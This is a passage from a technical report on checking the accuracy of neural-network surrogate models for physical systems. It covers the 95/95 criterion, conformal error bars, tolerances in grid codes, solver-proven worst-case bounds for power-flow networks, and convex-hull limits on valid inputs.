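A pointwise band is hard to test because a surrogate has infinitely many possible inputs. For some networks, developers can prove that no input in a region puts the surrogate's output outside the band, as the next section explains. They can instead use statistics to claim, with a stated level of confidence, that a given share of cases lies within the band.

Nuclear safety analysts commonly use the 95/95 criterion, which requires them to show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible outcomes stay within a limit. The criterion is part of an approach called best estimate plus uncertainty. Wu and colleagues write that this approach has been developing since the late 1980s and that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts it. In this approach, analysts run a realistic physics model many times, draw the uncertain inputs at random for each run, and examine the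 spread of a result such as the highest fuel temperature.

The number of runs follows from a short argument that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941. Let q be the unknown value that 95% of all possible results stay below. One random run has a 95% chance of falling below q, and n independent runs have a chance of 0.95ⁿ of all falling below it. The highest of the n results is therefore at or above q with probability

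1 − 0.95ⁿ

The probability that the highest of 58 randomly sampled runs exceeds the 95th percentile of the output is 0.949, and for 59 runs it is 0.952. An analyst who makes 59 runs and finds the highest result below the limit can therefore claim 95/95, meaning 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible results are below the limit. The rule needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and the number of runs required does not depend on the number of uncertain inputs. Using the second-highest result, which depends less on one extreme run, requires 93 runs.

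The argument requires independent random draws, which rules out several practices from the previous section. Points from a Latin hypercube or a Sobol sequence are not independent. Discarding three failed runs out of 59 lowers the confidence to 94.3%, and lowers it further if the solver fails mainly in severe cases. Repeating the runs after a bad result also lowers the confidence. A plant that only just fails the criterion has about a 5% chance of passing with one set of 59 runs, and almost a 10% chance of passing at least one of two sets.

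The same sample size works for a surrogate's error. A developer draws 59 operating points at random from the intended use and compares the surrogate with the physics model at each one. If the largest underestimate is 0.28 points, then with 95% confidence the surrogate underestimates by no more than 0.28 points in at least 95% of that use.

The 59-run rule is attractive when each run is slow, but a surrogate can produce a million results and locate q almost exactly. All of those results contain the surrogate's error, however, and running it more times will not reduce that error. The analyst has to add an allowance for the error to q before comparing it with the limit.

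#### A limit on critical heat flux

Critical heat flux is the heat flow per unit area at which boiling water stops cooling a hot surface effectively, because steam keeps the liquid away from it. A fuel rod that reaches it heats up quickly. Analysts therefore track the ratio of the predicted critical heat flux to the actual heat flux at the hottest rod. Any ratio above 1 would be safe if predictions were perfect, but they have errors, so the ratio has to stay above a higher limit. That limit is usually chosen so that the hottest rod avoids critical heat flux with 95% probability at 95% confidence.

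To find the limit, engineers measure critical heat flux in heated test sections and divide each measured value by the predicted one. Suppose these quotients follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.08. A lower bound that meets 95/95 is

mean − k · standard deviation

The factor k would be 1.645 if the mean and standard deviation were known exactly. It rises to 1.927 when they are estimated from 100 tests and to 2.911 when they are estimated from 10. With 100 tests, the bound is 0.846, so the true critical heat flux could be as low as 84.6% of the prediction, and the limit on the ratio is 1/0.846 = 1.18. With 10 tests, the limit is 1.30. With the same prediction method, the reactor could therefore run its hottest rod at 85% of the predicted critical heat flux after 100 tests, but only at 77% after 10.

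The scatter of the quotients has an equally direct effect. *Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification* (Cazzola, Ghione and colleagues, 2026) cites root-mean-square percentage errors of 66% and 36% for two established prediction methods on a benchmark of tube experiments, and 12% for an early machine-learned model. Errors of 36% would leave little usable power, which is a good reason to calculate the scatter from tests close to the fuel's own operating conditions.

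### Error bars from held-back cases

Split conformal prediction attaches an error bar to each prediction, using the errors the surrogate made on cases held back from training. It works for any surrogate and any distribution of errors. Wu and colleagues derive it from the ranks of those errors:

1. Train the surrogate on one set of cases and hold back n others, the calibration set.
2. Compute the absolute error L = |y − ŷ| for each calibration case and sort the errors from smallest to largest, L₍₁₎ to L₍ₙ₎.
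3. Choose a target coverage 1 − α, such as 90%, and compute k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up to a whole number.
4. Report each new prediction as ŷ ± L₍ₖ₎.

The sorted errors divide the number line into n + 1 intervals. If the new case resembles the calibration cases, its error is equally likely to fall into any of these intervals. The chance that the error is no larger than L₍ₖ₎ is then at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because of how step 3 sets k.

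The rank k cannot exceed n, the number of calibration cases, so a calibration set can be too small. For a 90% bar, eight cases give k = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9, but there are only eight errors. Nine cases give k = 0.9 × 10 = 9, so nine is the minimum. A 95% bar needs at least 19 cases and a 99% bar at least 99.

Suppose nine calibration runs of the electrolyser surrogate give errors of 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07, 0.09, 0.12, 0.15, 0.21 and 0.28 points. The 90% bar is then ±0.28 points, the largest error. With 19 runs, it would be the second-largest error. For a one-sided bar, the developer sorts the signed errors y − ŷ instead and adds the chosen one to each prediction.

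#### Exchangeability

The derivation assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, so their joint distribution is the same in any order. Wu and colleagues note that this is a weaker condition than independence, but it is still easy to violate. Calibration runs spread evenly over all loads are not exchangeable with cases from a plant that spends most of the year near full load. Consecutive rows from a logger also do not count as separate calibration cases, as the two-stack example showed. A change in operating conditions after calibration breaks the assumption too, a problem that also arises with run-time alarms.

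A bar calibrated on physics runs also leaves out the physics model's own error.

#### One width for every prediction

The basic conformal method gives every prediction the same error bar, whether the surrogate is accurate there or not. Wu and colleagues illustrated this with 1,000 points from a random function whose standard deviation rose from 0.1 at both ends to 1.0 in the middle. The conformal bar around a neural network's predictions was too wide at the ends and too narrow in the middle. Even a model that predicted the function's mean perfectly would need a constant bar of about ±1.3 to cover 95% of the data, and that bar would cover only about 81% of the points in the middle.

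A single error bar width could also be too narrow for the electrolyser at low load, where the hydrogen curve is steep. One remedy is to train a second model to predict the size of the error, divide each calibration error by that prediction, and multiply the resulting bar by the predicted error for each new case. In the same example, this helped only in part of the range when the second model was a neural network, but gave bars close to the correct ones when both models were gradient-boosted decision trees. Another remedy is to calibrate each part of the input range separately, but this splits the calibration cases into small sets.

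### Average coverage and 95/95

Small calibration sets expose a weakness in the conformal guarantee. The promised 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, but the developer has only one. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, give the distribution of the coverage C that a single set produces:

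C ~ Beta(k, n − k + 1)

Coverage averages k/(n + 1), as derived above, but the coverage of an individual error bar can be well below that. With 100 calibration cases and a target of 90%, about 46% of error bars cover less than 90% of new cases, and about 10% cover less than 86%. With the minimum of nine cases, the chance that coverage is below c is c⁹, so one "90%" error bar in twenty would cover less than 72%.

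Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues propose a different guarantee, in which the user sets a minimum coverage and the confidence of achieving it. The bar is the kth smallest calibration error, where k is the smallest rank that meets both requirements. For 90% coverage with 95% confidence and 100 calibration cases, this is the 96th smallest error, whereas the standard method uses the 91st. If the bar is the largest of n errors, the chance that coverage reaches 95% is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, the formula behind the 59-run rule. A conformal bar set at the largest of 59 errors therefore meets the 95/95 criterion, while the standard 95% bar from the same cases does not.

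| Error used as the bar (59 cases) | Average coverage (%) | Chance that coverage is at least 95% (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Third largest (standard 95% bar) | 95.0 | 57 |
| Second largest | 96.7 | 80 |
| Largest | 98.3 | 95 |

The stronger guarantee makes the bars wider. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues suggest lowering the minimum coverage or the confidence if the bars become too wide to be useful. The choice of guarantee matters less with large calibration sets. With 1,000 cases, most standard 90% bars have a true coverage between 88 and 92%.

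They also recommend checking coverage on a separate test set, with a Clopper-Pearson interval to account for the set's limited size. If 95 out of 100 test cases fall inside their error bars, the 95% interval for the true coverage runs from 88.7% to 98.4%. Because this interval includes 90%, the test could not distinguish error bars that cover 95% of cases from ones that cover only 90%.

When several errors are involved, the allowed failure rate also has to be divided among their bands. If the 0.6-point band for the physics model and the 0.3-point band for the surrogate each hold in 95% of cases, both hold in at least 90%, whether or not the errors are independent. An engineer who wants 95% overall could require 97.5% from each band, or a higher rate for the surrogate and a lower one for the physics model, since reference cases for the surrogate are easier to obtain.

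Neither guarantee limits the size of the error when the true value falls outside the bar, or where in the operating range this happens. The uncovered 5% could all occur at low load. For a controller that makes a prediction every second, 5% adds up to 72 minutes a day. That may be acceptable if a separate hydrogen sensor can stop the plant, but it would be a poor basis for removing the sensor.

### Tolerances in grid codes

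Grid operators have long needed written tolerances because they rely on simulation models from plant owners. Owners supply these models before a wind farm or battery connects, and operators use them to study how the grid would respond to faults. The tolerances mainly apply to differences between the model and measurements from the real equipment, a comparison this report calls validation.

The table compares the current-generation rules in AEMO's *Power System Model Guidelines* (2023) with those in *Requirements for simulation models* from Energinet, the Danish grid operator. AEMO reissued its guidelines in September 2025, and its *Power System Model Guidelines (PSMG) and Data Sheets Consultation* (2025) described the proposed changes as non-material.

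| Operator and quantity | Tolerance | Relative to |
|---|---|---|
| AEMO: power during a disturbance | 10% for 95% of samples | total change |
| AEMO: internal control signals | 10% for 90% of samples | total change |
| AEMO: final settled power | stricter of 2% and 10% | capacity (2%), total change (10%) |
| Energinet: power before a fault | maximum 15%, mean ±10%, mean absolute 12% | rated power |
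| Energinet: power during and after a fault | maximum 17%, mean ±15%, mean absolute 17% | rated power |
| Energinet: active current during a fault | maximum 50%, mean ±30%, mean absolute 40% | nominal current |
| Energinet: settled value after a new set point | 2% | rated power |

The choice of denominator makes a large difference. If a 100 MW plant changes its output by 10 MW after a fault, AEMO accepts a deviation of 1 MW and Energinet accepts 17 MW. Because 17 MW is more than the change itself, a model that missed such a small response altogether could still pass under Energinet's limit. The example exaggerates the gap in practice, since Energinet's tests use short circuits and similar events, in which output usually swings much further.

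AEMO's approach has the opposite weakness. During the 2018 consultation, the turbine manufacturer Senvion objected that errors measured relative to the change become misleading when the change is very small. For a change of 0.5 MW, AEMO's 10% tolerance would be 0.05 MW, although an error of that size hardly affects the grid. The rule for settled power does not loosen this limit, because the stricter criterion applies, and the 10% criterion is always stricter for changes below 20% of capacity.

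AEMO also calculates its tolerance bands from the model's response rather than the plant's, which slightly favours models that overestimate the change. If the plant's output changes by 50 MW and the tolerance is 10%, models that give 55 MW and 45 MW are both wrong by 5 MW, but the first passes because its tolerance is 5.5 MW and the second fails because its tolerance is 4.5 MW.

Energinet limits the maximum error as well as averages. During a fault, its limits on maximum and mean absolute error for power are both 17%. If both apply to the same samples, the limit on the mean is redundant, since the mean cannot exceed the maximum.

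For sudden changes, AEMO allows an error in timing as an alternative to one in size. Suppose a plant's output rises by 50 MW in 100 milliseconds and the model follows 15 milliseconds late. The model is then 7.5 MW off during the rise, or 15% of the change. A band that limited only the size of the error at each moment would reject this model even though it reproduces the event almost exactly, but AEMO accepts it because the delay is less than 20 milliseconds.

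AEMO's "95% of samples" rule applies to successive moments of one disturbance. These samples are far from independent, and the rule gives no confidence about the next disturbance, so it is not a 95/95 claim. The result also depends on where the test window ends. AEMO ends it when the response has returned to within 5% of the model's largest change, and the definition includes no reason for choosing 5%. A 2% threshold would lengthen the window. If that raised the number of samples from 1,000 to 1,500, most of the extra samples would come from the nearly settled response, which is easier to match, and 75 samples could miss the band instead of 50.

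#### Comparing one model with another

AEMO's guidance covers a case that closely resembles a surrogate and its physics model. Plant owners often supply both a detailed model that follows the electrical waveform and a simpler one that follows only its averaged magnitude. Before measurements from the plant exist, AEMO lets them compare the simple model with the detailed one, which stands in for the plant. For small disturbances, rise time, overshoot and settling time should differ by less than 10%, and both models should settle at the same value. AEMO expects larger differences in the first fraction of a cycle after a severe fault, where the simple model leaves out some of the physics.

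Owners must still validate both models against the installed plant after the comparison. A neural network might also fail because, for the simpler type of model, AEMO requires diagrams that show every control block explicitly and does not accept black boxes.

#### Where the numbers come from

The draft report on AEMO's *Power System Model Guidelines* (2018) traces the accuracy criteria to older guidelines, in place since 2008, which AEMO revised with an industry working group. Powerlink, Queensland's transmission company, asked for more development and testing to make sure the criteria were "meaningful and practical". AEMO kept the criteria unchanged, replying that Powerlink had helped develop them and had suggested no specific improvement. Senvion wanted AEMO to follow an international standard that expresses errors relative to rated values. AEMO replied that its own requirements were necessary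 and appropriate. Neither reply includes a calculation that leads to 10%.

Energinet likewise lists its limits without deriving them. International standards do not necessarily provide a derivation either. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Wind energy generation systems* (2020) explains how to compare measured and simulated responses. Senvion described an earlier part of the same series as leaving the accuracy limits to the system operator.

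Long use is some evidence that these thresholds are workable, but it does not show that 10% is safe where 15% would not be. To show that, an operator would have to vary the models by those amounts and see how far the grid's operating limits move. AEMO does not rely on the thresholds alone. If an inaccurate model puts the grid at risk, AEMO can demand more tests or a revised model, and can restrict the plant's operation until the problem is solved.

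A surrogate advertised as accurate to 5% needs the same calculation. At a predicted 3.1% hydrogen, a 5% error is 0.16 percentage points, about half the surrogate error that the electrolyser's margin allows. At full load, where the prediction is 1.96% and an operator may be working to the 2% limit, a 5% error could put the plant over that limit.

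## Bounding the largest error over a whole operating region

The statistical methods in the previous section limit how often a surrogate's error exceeds its error bar, but not how large the error then is. A test set cannot settle this either, because the largest error may lie between the test points. Take f(x) = x² on the range from 0 to 1 as the physics model, and this function with one ReLU as the surrogate:

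S(x) = 0.5x + ReLU(x − 0.5)

At x = 0, 0.5 and 1, the surrogate gives 0, 0.25 and 1, as x² does, so a test at these points finds no error. Between these points, the surrogate follows straight lines that lie above the curve. It gives 0.125 instead of 0.0625 at x = 0.25, and 0.625 instead of 0.5625 at x = 0.75. The error at both points is 0.0625, the largest for any x from 0 to 1.

The two-unit electrolyser surrogate has the same flaw. Its errors at the test points of 0.6 and 0.8 A/cm² are under 0.28 percentage points, within a ±0.3-point band. But its largest error between 0.5 and 1.0 A/cm² is 0.31 points, which is outside the band and occurs at an untested current, 0.71 A/cm².

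With one input, a developer can test more points. But one power grid discussed below has 199 loads, and testing every combination of just each load's lowest and highest values would take 2¹⁹⁹ runs, or about 8 × 10⁵⁹.

### The search as an optimisation problem

Instead of sampling, the developer can have an optimisation solver search for the worst input:

maximise |S(x) − f(x)| over all x in the operating region

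This splits into two problems. Maximising S(x) − f(x) gives the largest overestimate, and maximising f(x) − S(x) gives the largest underestimate.

Solvers for such problems commonly use branch and bound. They divide the problem into smaller parts and track both the largest error found at an actual input and a proven upper bound on the error. They drop any part whose upper bound is below the largest error already found. When the two values are equal, they give the exact maximum error. If the solver runs out of time first, the upper bound is still valid, but it may be far above the true maximum.

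The solver also needs the network's equations, and the kink in each ReLU makes these awkward. Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, used an encoding that replaces the kink with four linear inequalities and a binary variable b, which is either 0 or 1. If z is the input to the ReLU, h its output, and l and u are lower and upper bounds on z, with l < 0 < u, then

h ≥ 0

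h ≥ z

h ≤ u · b

h ≤ z − l · (1 − b)

If b = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force h = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. If b = 0, the first and third force h = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. The encoding therefore reproduces the ReLU exactly, provided that l and u are valid bounds. If the bounds are too narrow, the encoding excludes real inputs, but making them too wide slows the solver.

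In the x² example, z = x − 0.5, so l = −0.5 and u = 0.5. The search for the largest overestimate becomes:

maximise 0.5x + h − x²

subject to h ≥ 0, h ≥ x − 0.5, h ≤ 0.5b, h ≤ x − 0.5b, 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, b = 0 or 1

With b = 0, the objective is 0.5x − x², which peaks at x = 0.25. With b = 1, it is 1.5x − 0.5 − x², which peaks at x = 0.75. The maximum is 0.0625 in both cases. The opposite objective, x² − 0.5x − h, is never above zero, so the surrogate never underestimates.

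A network with 150 ReLUs has 2¹⁵⁰ possible on-off patterns, and branch and bound is practical only because it can discard most of them in large groups. If the physics equation is linear, the whole task is a mixed-integer linear program, for which good solvers exist. The same is true if the reference is piecewise linear, like the controller that a network replaces in *Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations* (2022). Products of variables make the problem harder. The electrolyser formula contains one because it enters the solver as y · (i + 0.02) = 2, with y in per cent.

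### Trading tightness for speed

A relaxation makes the problem easier by allowing values the network cannot produce. The simplest one lets b take any value between 0 and 1. In the x² example, h can then be as large as 0.5x, so the objective becomes x − x², with a maximum of 0.25 at x = 0.5, where the true error is zero. This bound is valid but four times the true maximum error. It is tight enough to prove that the surrogate meets a tolerance of 0.3, but not 0.1, which the surrogate also meets. Splitting the range at 0.5 keeps the ReLU either on or off throughout each half, so the bound becomes exact, at 0.0625.

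Bound propagation methods such as CROWN enclose each ReLU between two straight lines and carry these lines through the network layer by layer. This takes little more than multiplication and addition, so it runs fast on graphics processors. An extension, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of the lines and splits ReLUs into their on and off cases when the first result is inconclusive.

In *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems*, Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis (2023) applied it to a network with ten layers and 1,000 ReLUs that sets the generators of a 300-bus grid (a bus is a node where lines, generators or loads connect). Each load could vary by 25% either way. They checked all 68 generator limits at once by adding layers that compute the smallest margin to any limit, using the identity min(x, y) = x − ReLU(x − y).

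α,β-CROWN proved in 18 seconds that the network would never exceed the limits when they were raised to 120% of their nominal values. Gurobi, a commercial general-purpose solver, had not finished after an hour, though it ran without a graphics processor. Both programs found violations at the nominal limits and at 110%, so the fast method mainly showed that this network was not fit for use. In a separate four-bus example, Chevalier and colleagues tried a relaxation without splitting. In four of the tests it could not determine whether the network was safe, although the exact solution showed that it was.

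### Guarantees for optimal power flow

Optimal power flow is the task of finding the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand without overloading a generator or a line. Venzke and colleagues used the DC version, a linear approximation that treats every voltage magnitude as constant. They trained networks for seven grids of 9 to 300 buses, each with three hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, to predict the generator outputs directly from the loads. Each load could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum.

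For each grid, they solved 100,000 sampled cases for training and testing, then compared the largest limit violation in all those samples with the maximum from the solver. The table shows five of the grids, and each value is an average over five trained networks.

| Buses | Generators: largest in samples (MW) | Generators: solver maximum (MW) | Lines: largest in samples (MW) | Lines: solver maximum (MW) |
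|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 39 | 51.9 | 270.6 | 37.2 | 120.0 |
| 57 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 300 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

On average, the solver's maximum was 6.7 times the largest sampled violation. For the lines of the 118-bus grid it was 32.7 times, which exceeds the gap of up to one order of magnitude described in the abstract. On the 57-bus grid, the solver found that no combination of loads in the region would overload a line.

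These figures compare the network with fixed limits. To compare it with the correct answer, Venzke and colleagues added the conditions that define the cheapest solution to the solver's constraints. The solver could then maximise the difference between the network's output and the true optimum. On the 118-bus grid, the network's mean absolute error was 0.31% of a generator's range. The largest error in the samples was 35%, and the solver's maximum was 266%. Across the five grids they could solve, the solver's maximum averaged about 12 times the largest sampled error.

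On a laptop, the limit-violation analysis took about five minutes per network, most of it spent tightening the bounds l and u. The comparison with the true optimum took 0.3 minutes on average for the four smallest grids and 25.6 minutes for the 118-bus grid. It did not finish within three hours for the 162- and 300-bus grids.

To reduce the number of binary variables, Venzke and colleagues fixed every ReLU that was always on or always off in the sampled data, which was more than half of the ReLUs. This weakens the guarantee because it would wrongly fix a ReLU that switches only in an unsampled corner of the region, and the solver would then leave that corner out of its search. Fixing only ReLUs whose bounds l and u have the same sign avoids the problem.

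#### Why the worst cases lie at the edges

The worst inputs lay at the boundary of the region, which random sampling rarely reaches when there are many input variables. The 118-bus grid has 99 loads. If they were all the same size and each varied independently between 60 and 100% of its maximum, their total would average 80% of the maximum, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points. Nearly all of 100,000 samples would have a total between 75 and 85%. The data would include nothing like an evening when every load is near its peak, even though such an evening is within the region.

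Venzke and colleagues kept the same networks and narrowed the region from 60–100% to 68–92%. On the three grids they tried, every maximum fell below 20% of its original value. They recommend training a network on a wider region than the one it will operate in.

The boundary also includes combinations that may never occur, such as one district at its peak while its neighbour is at 60%. The largest error over the whole region can therefore be much larger than any error that will occur in operation.

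### Bounds for AC power flow

In AC power flow, voltages vary, and power depends on products of voltages. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis (2022), in *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow*, put these equations directly into the objective:

maximise xᵀMx − S(x)

Here x lists the real and imaginary parts of the bus voltages, and M is a table of constants that turns them into one output, such as the power fed into the grid at a particular bus. The result is the largest underestimate of that output.

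The quadratic term makes this problem much harder than the DC one. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis cite an earlier study of AC optimal power flow on a 39-bus grid, in which the solver could not find the worst line overload within five hours. They therefore relaxed both the binary variables and the quadratic terms. The resulting convex problem is easier to solve but gives a very loose bound. To tighten it, they solved the problem repeatedly, each time adding the constraints that the last solution had violated most. After ten rounds, they ran Gurobi on the original problem for the same total time.

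| Buses | ReLUs | Mean time per output, active / reactive power (s) | Gurobi's bound divided by theirs, mean, active / reactive power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 25 | 12 / 12 | 10.1 / 8.5 |
| 57 | 50 | 274 / 325 | 3.7 / 2.1 |
| 118 | 75 | 773 / 836 | 2.2 / 0.91 |
| 200 | 100 | 2,297 / 2,560 | 949 / 273 |

Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis's bounds were usually tighter than Gurobi's, though Gurobi did slightly better on average for reactive power on the 118-bus grid. They deliberately left out the size of the bounds because it depends on how a network was trained and what it is for. The table therefore does not show whether any of these surrogates is accurate enough to use.

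Each run also covers only one output and one direction of error. The 200-bus surrogate has 1,090 outputs, so bounding all of them in both directions would take about 60 days on one machine, at 40 minutes per run.

### Reducing the worst case during training

A developer who finds an unacceptable maximum error can narrow the region or train the network differently. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, added a training penalty for breaking the conditions that define the cheapest solution. The worst generator violation fell from 572 to 209 MW on the 118-bus grid and from 1,725 to 696 MW on the 162-bus grid. Training took almost three times as long. On the 118-bus grid, the mean error also rose from 0.68% to 1.24%, so selecting by average error would have favoured the network with the larger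 worst-case violation.

In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) train the network to reduce both its ordinary error and an upper bound on its violations over the whole region. CROWN repeatedly computes this bound during training. The researchers tested the method on grids of 57 to 793 buses, using networks with three hidden layers of 75 to 250 neurons.

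After training, they searched for the smallest bound that the stronger α,β-CROWN could prove. They lowered the proposed bound after each proof and raised it after each counterexample or timeout. They limited the search to 100 seconds for the two smaller grids and 300 seconds for the larger ones. The table gives the results for networks that predict the voltage at every bus. The violations are in per unit, where 1 is the nominal voltage.

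| Buses | Standard training: largest in tests | Standard training: proven bound | Worst-case penalty: largest in tests | Worst-case penalty: proven bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 118 | 0.03 | 1.32 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 300 | 0.13 | 2.73 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 793 | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

On the 793-bus grid, the bound fell by a factor of 150, while the largest violation found in the tests rose from 0.01 to 0.05. The penalty may have removed extreme cases that the tests missed. It is also likely that the penalty made the network easier to verify, so the bound moved closer to a true maximum that was never near the original bound of 53. Giraud and colleagues attribute the huge bounds on generator power in the standard networks mainly to loose relaxations and the time limit.

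A provable bound is useful to an operator whatever the reason for the improvement, but 0.35 is still too large because it would allow a voltage to violate its limit by 35% of the nominal value. The clearest success was on the 57-bus grid, where a proof showed that the network trained with the penalty never overloads a line. On the largest grid, the penalty lengthened training from 19.9 to 28.3 hours.

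### Equations and simulation codes

The physics in all of these grid studies can be written as a short list of algebraic equations. A simulation code may take thousands of time steps and iterate within each one, so encoding it exactly would require a copy of the equations for every step and every mesh cell.

Giraud and colleagues ran into this obstacle with a second type of network, which predicts only the generator settings and leaves the rest of the grid's state to a conventional power-flow solver. The solver iterates towards its answer and has no closed formula through which to propagate bounds, so they could verify the generator settings but not the resulting line flows. *Closing the Loop* (2022) similarly reports that a dynamic model of the North Sea Wind Power Hub was too complex for worst-case guarantees over all inputs.

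Some equations that are too nonlinear for a standard solver are still manageable in small pieces. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, divide the region into boxes and replace the physics in each box with a straight-line approximation plus a proven limit on its error. For x² in a box with centre c and half-width δ,

x² = c² + 2c(x − c) + (x − c)²

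The last term lies between 0 and δ². Dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into ten equal boxes gives δ = 0.05, so the approximation is off by at most 0.0025. The method can therefore prove that the surrogate's largest error is at most 0.065, close to the true value of 0.0625. If the result for a box is inconclusive, the program splits that box again.

For networks with three layers of 64 ReLUs, this took 0.35 to 95 seconds on ten systems with up to seven inputs. An older solver for nonlinear equations failed to finish eight of the ten within an hour.

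In another test, a network predicted 50 future steps of a system with two inputs. Its mean squared error on held-back data was 0.002, a typical error of 0.045, which is less than half the tolerance of 0.1. The program still found two input points where the error exceeded the tolerance, and it certified 99.03% of the region. Mathiesen and colleagues point out that an operator could block the uncertified part and use the network in the rest.

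The computation needed grows quickly as the reference becomes more complicated. When Mathiesen and colleagues used a network with 4.2 million parameters as the reference for a smaller one, the proof took 89 hours and 3.5 million boxes, even with only three inputs.

If the equations are not available at all, a proof needs some other limit on how the physics behaves between runs. One option is a Lipschitz constant L, which caps how fast the output can change:

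|f(x) − f(c)| ≤ L · |x − c|

The electrolyser formula is steepest at 0.1 A/cm², where L is 139 percentage points per A/cm². To guarantee that the hydrogen content stays within 0.1 percentage points of its value at the nearest run, a developer would need 625 evenly spaced runs between 0.1 and 1.0 A/cm². A second input with the same sensitivity would raise this to about 390,000. The developer also has to know L, but test runs of a large code give only an unproven estimate.

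For codes like the reactor-accident program in the first section, developers can still prove properties of the network alone, for instance that it never predicts a negative pressure. Such proofs rule out absurd outputs, but they do not bound the surrogate's error.

### What a bound leaves out

A proven bound holds only for the equations in the solver, so it does not cover plant changes that those equations leave out, such as the thinned electrolyser membrane. In the margin calculation of the previous section, a proven bound could replace the surrogate's 0.3 points, but the 0.6 points for the physics model would remain. Likewise, the DC guarantees do not cover voltage problems, because the DC equations hold voltages constant.

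The bound also holds only inside the region. At x = 2, the surrogate of x² gives 2.5 instead of 4, an error 24 times the proven maximum. It can be harder to notice that a system has left the region. Venzke and colleagues assumed a fixed set of power lines, so their bounds no longer hold if one line is out of service, even if every load is within its permitted range.

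## Restricting inputs to the region covered by training data

Proven bounds and conformal error bars hold only for certain inputs, so a plant that relies on either needs a rule for deciding whether to accept the surrogate's answer for each new set of inputs.

The most common rule limits each input to a range, such as from the smallest to the largest value in the training data. Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models*, found such limits in the vast majority of earlier work. Together, the limits form a box, and they work well if the developer has sampled the whole box densely. But each limit applies to only one input, so the box can include combinations of inputs far from any training run.

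The convex hull is stricter. It is the smallest convex region that contains all the training points, and every point in it is a weighted average of them. With two inputs, it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points.

### The membership test

To test a query z against training points x₁ to xₙ, a solver looks for weights w₁ to wₙ that satisfy

wₖ ≥ 0, Σ wₖ = 1, Σ wₖxₖ = z

If such weights exist, z is in the hull. Searching for them is a linear programme with nothing to optimise. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020) point out in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* that a computer can solve it in polynomial time, whereas listing all the faces of the hull is much harder. If no such weights exist, there is a plane with z on one side and every training point on the other side or on the plane itself. Anyone can check that plane with a few multiplications, so it proves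 that z is outside the hull.

Suppose the developer of an electrolyser surrogate has four physics-model runs, at these temperatures (°C) and current densities (A/cm²): (50, 0.2), (50, 1.0), (80, 1.0) and (80, 2.0). The plant now needs a prediction at (78, 0.3). Both values are within the range limits of 50 to 80 °C and 0.2 to 2.0 A/cm².

The hull test fails. For the weighted average to reach 78 °C, the two 80 °C runs need 28/30 of the weight, or 93.3%, which leaves 6.7% for the two 50 °C runs. The lowest current this allows comes from the lower run at each temperature:

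0.933 × 1.0 + 0.067 × 0.2 = 0.947 A/cm²

No choice of weights gets down to 0.3. The separating plane, which is just a line when there are two inputs, is the one where this function equals zero:

g(T, i) = i − 0.2 − 0.8 · (T − 50)/30

The value of g is 0, 0.8, 0 and 1.0 at the four training points, in the order above, and −0.65 at the query. An average of nonnegative numbers cannot be negative, so the query cannot be an average of the training points.

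The hull fills exactly half of the box. The half outside the hull includes the hot, low-load corner. Hydrogen content is highest there because a warm membrane also lets more hydrogen through. Even the illustrative formula, which ignores temperature, gives a hydrogen content of 6.25% at 0.3 A/cm².

The four runs cannot settle what a surrogate predicts there. Both of these functions, in per cent, match all four runs to within 0.01 points:

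S₁ = 1.96 + 8.91 · ReLU(1 − i) − 0.97 · ReLU(i − 1)

S₂ = 1.96 − 0.212 · (T − 80) − 0.97 · (i − 1) − 7.94 · ReLU(i − 0.2 − 0.06 · (T − 50))

At the query, S₁ gives 8.2% and S₂ gives 3.1%, on opposite sides of the 4% explosion limit.

### Why optimisers find the gaps

A person choosing operating points may rarely land in a gap in the training data, but an optimiser often will, because it compares many predictions and keeps the best one. Suppose 1,000 designs have the same true cost, and the surrogate's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1%. The design that looks cheapest will, on average, look about 3.2% cheaper than it is. If errors are larger away from the training data, that design will usually come from there.

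The same problem affects safety limits, since the cheapest design often sits at a limit. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, u and v, each between 0 and 1. A point is safe if u + v ≤ 1, but the surrogate ignores u and accepts any v up to 1. It therefore underestimates the sum by u, so a 90% conformal margin calibrated on random points is about 0.9, and the surrogate with this margin accepts only v ≤ 0.1. The margin covers the error at 90% of random points, but an optimiser that maximises both inputs will always return u = 1 and v = 0.1, which is unsafe because the sum is 1.1.

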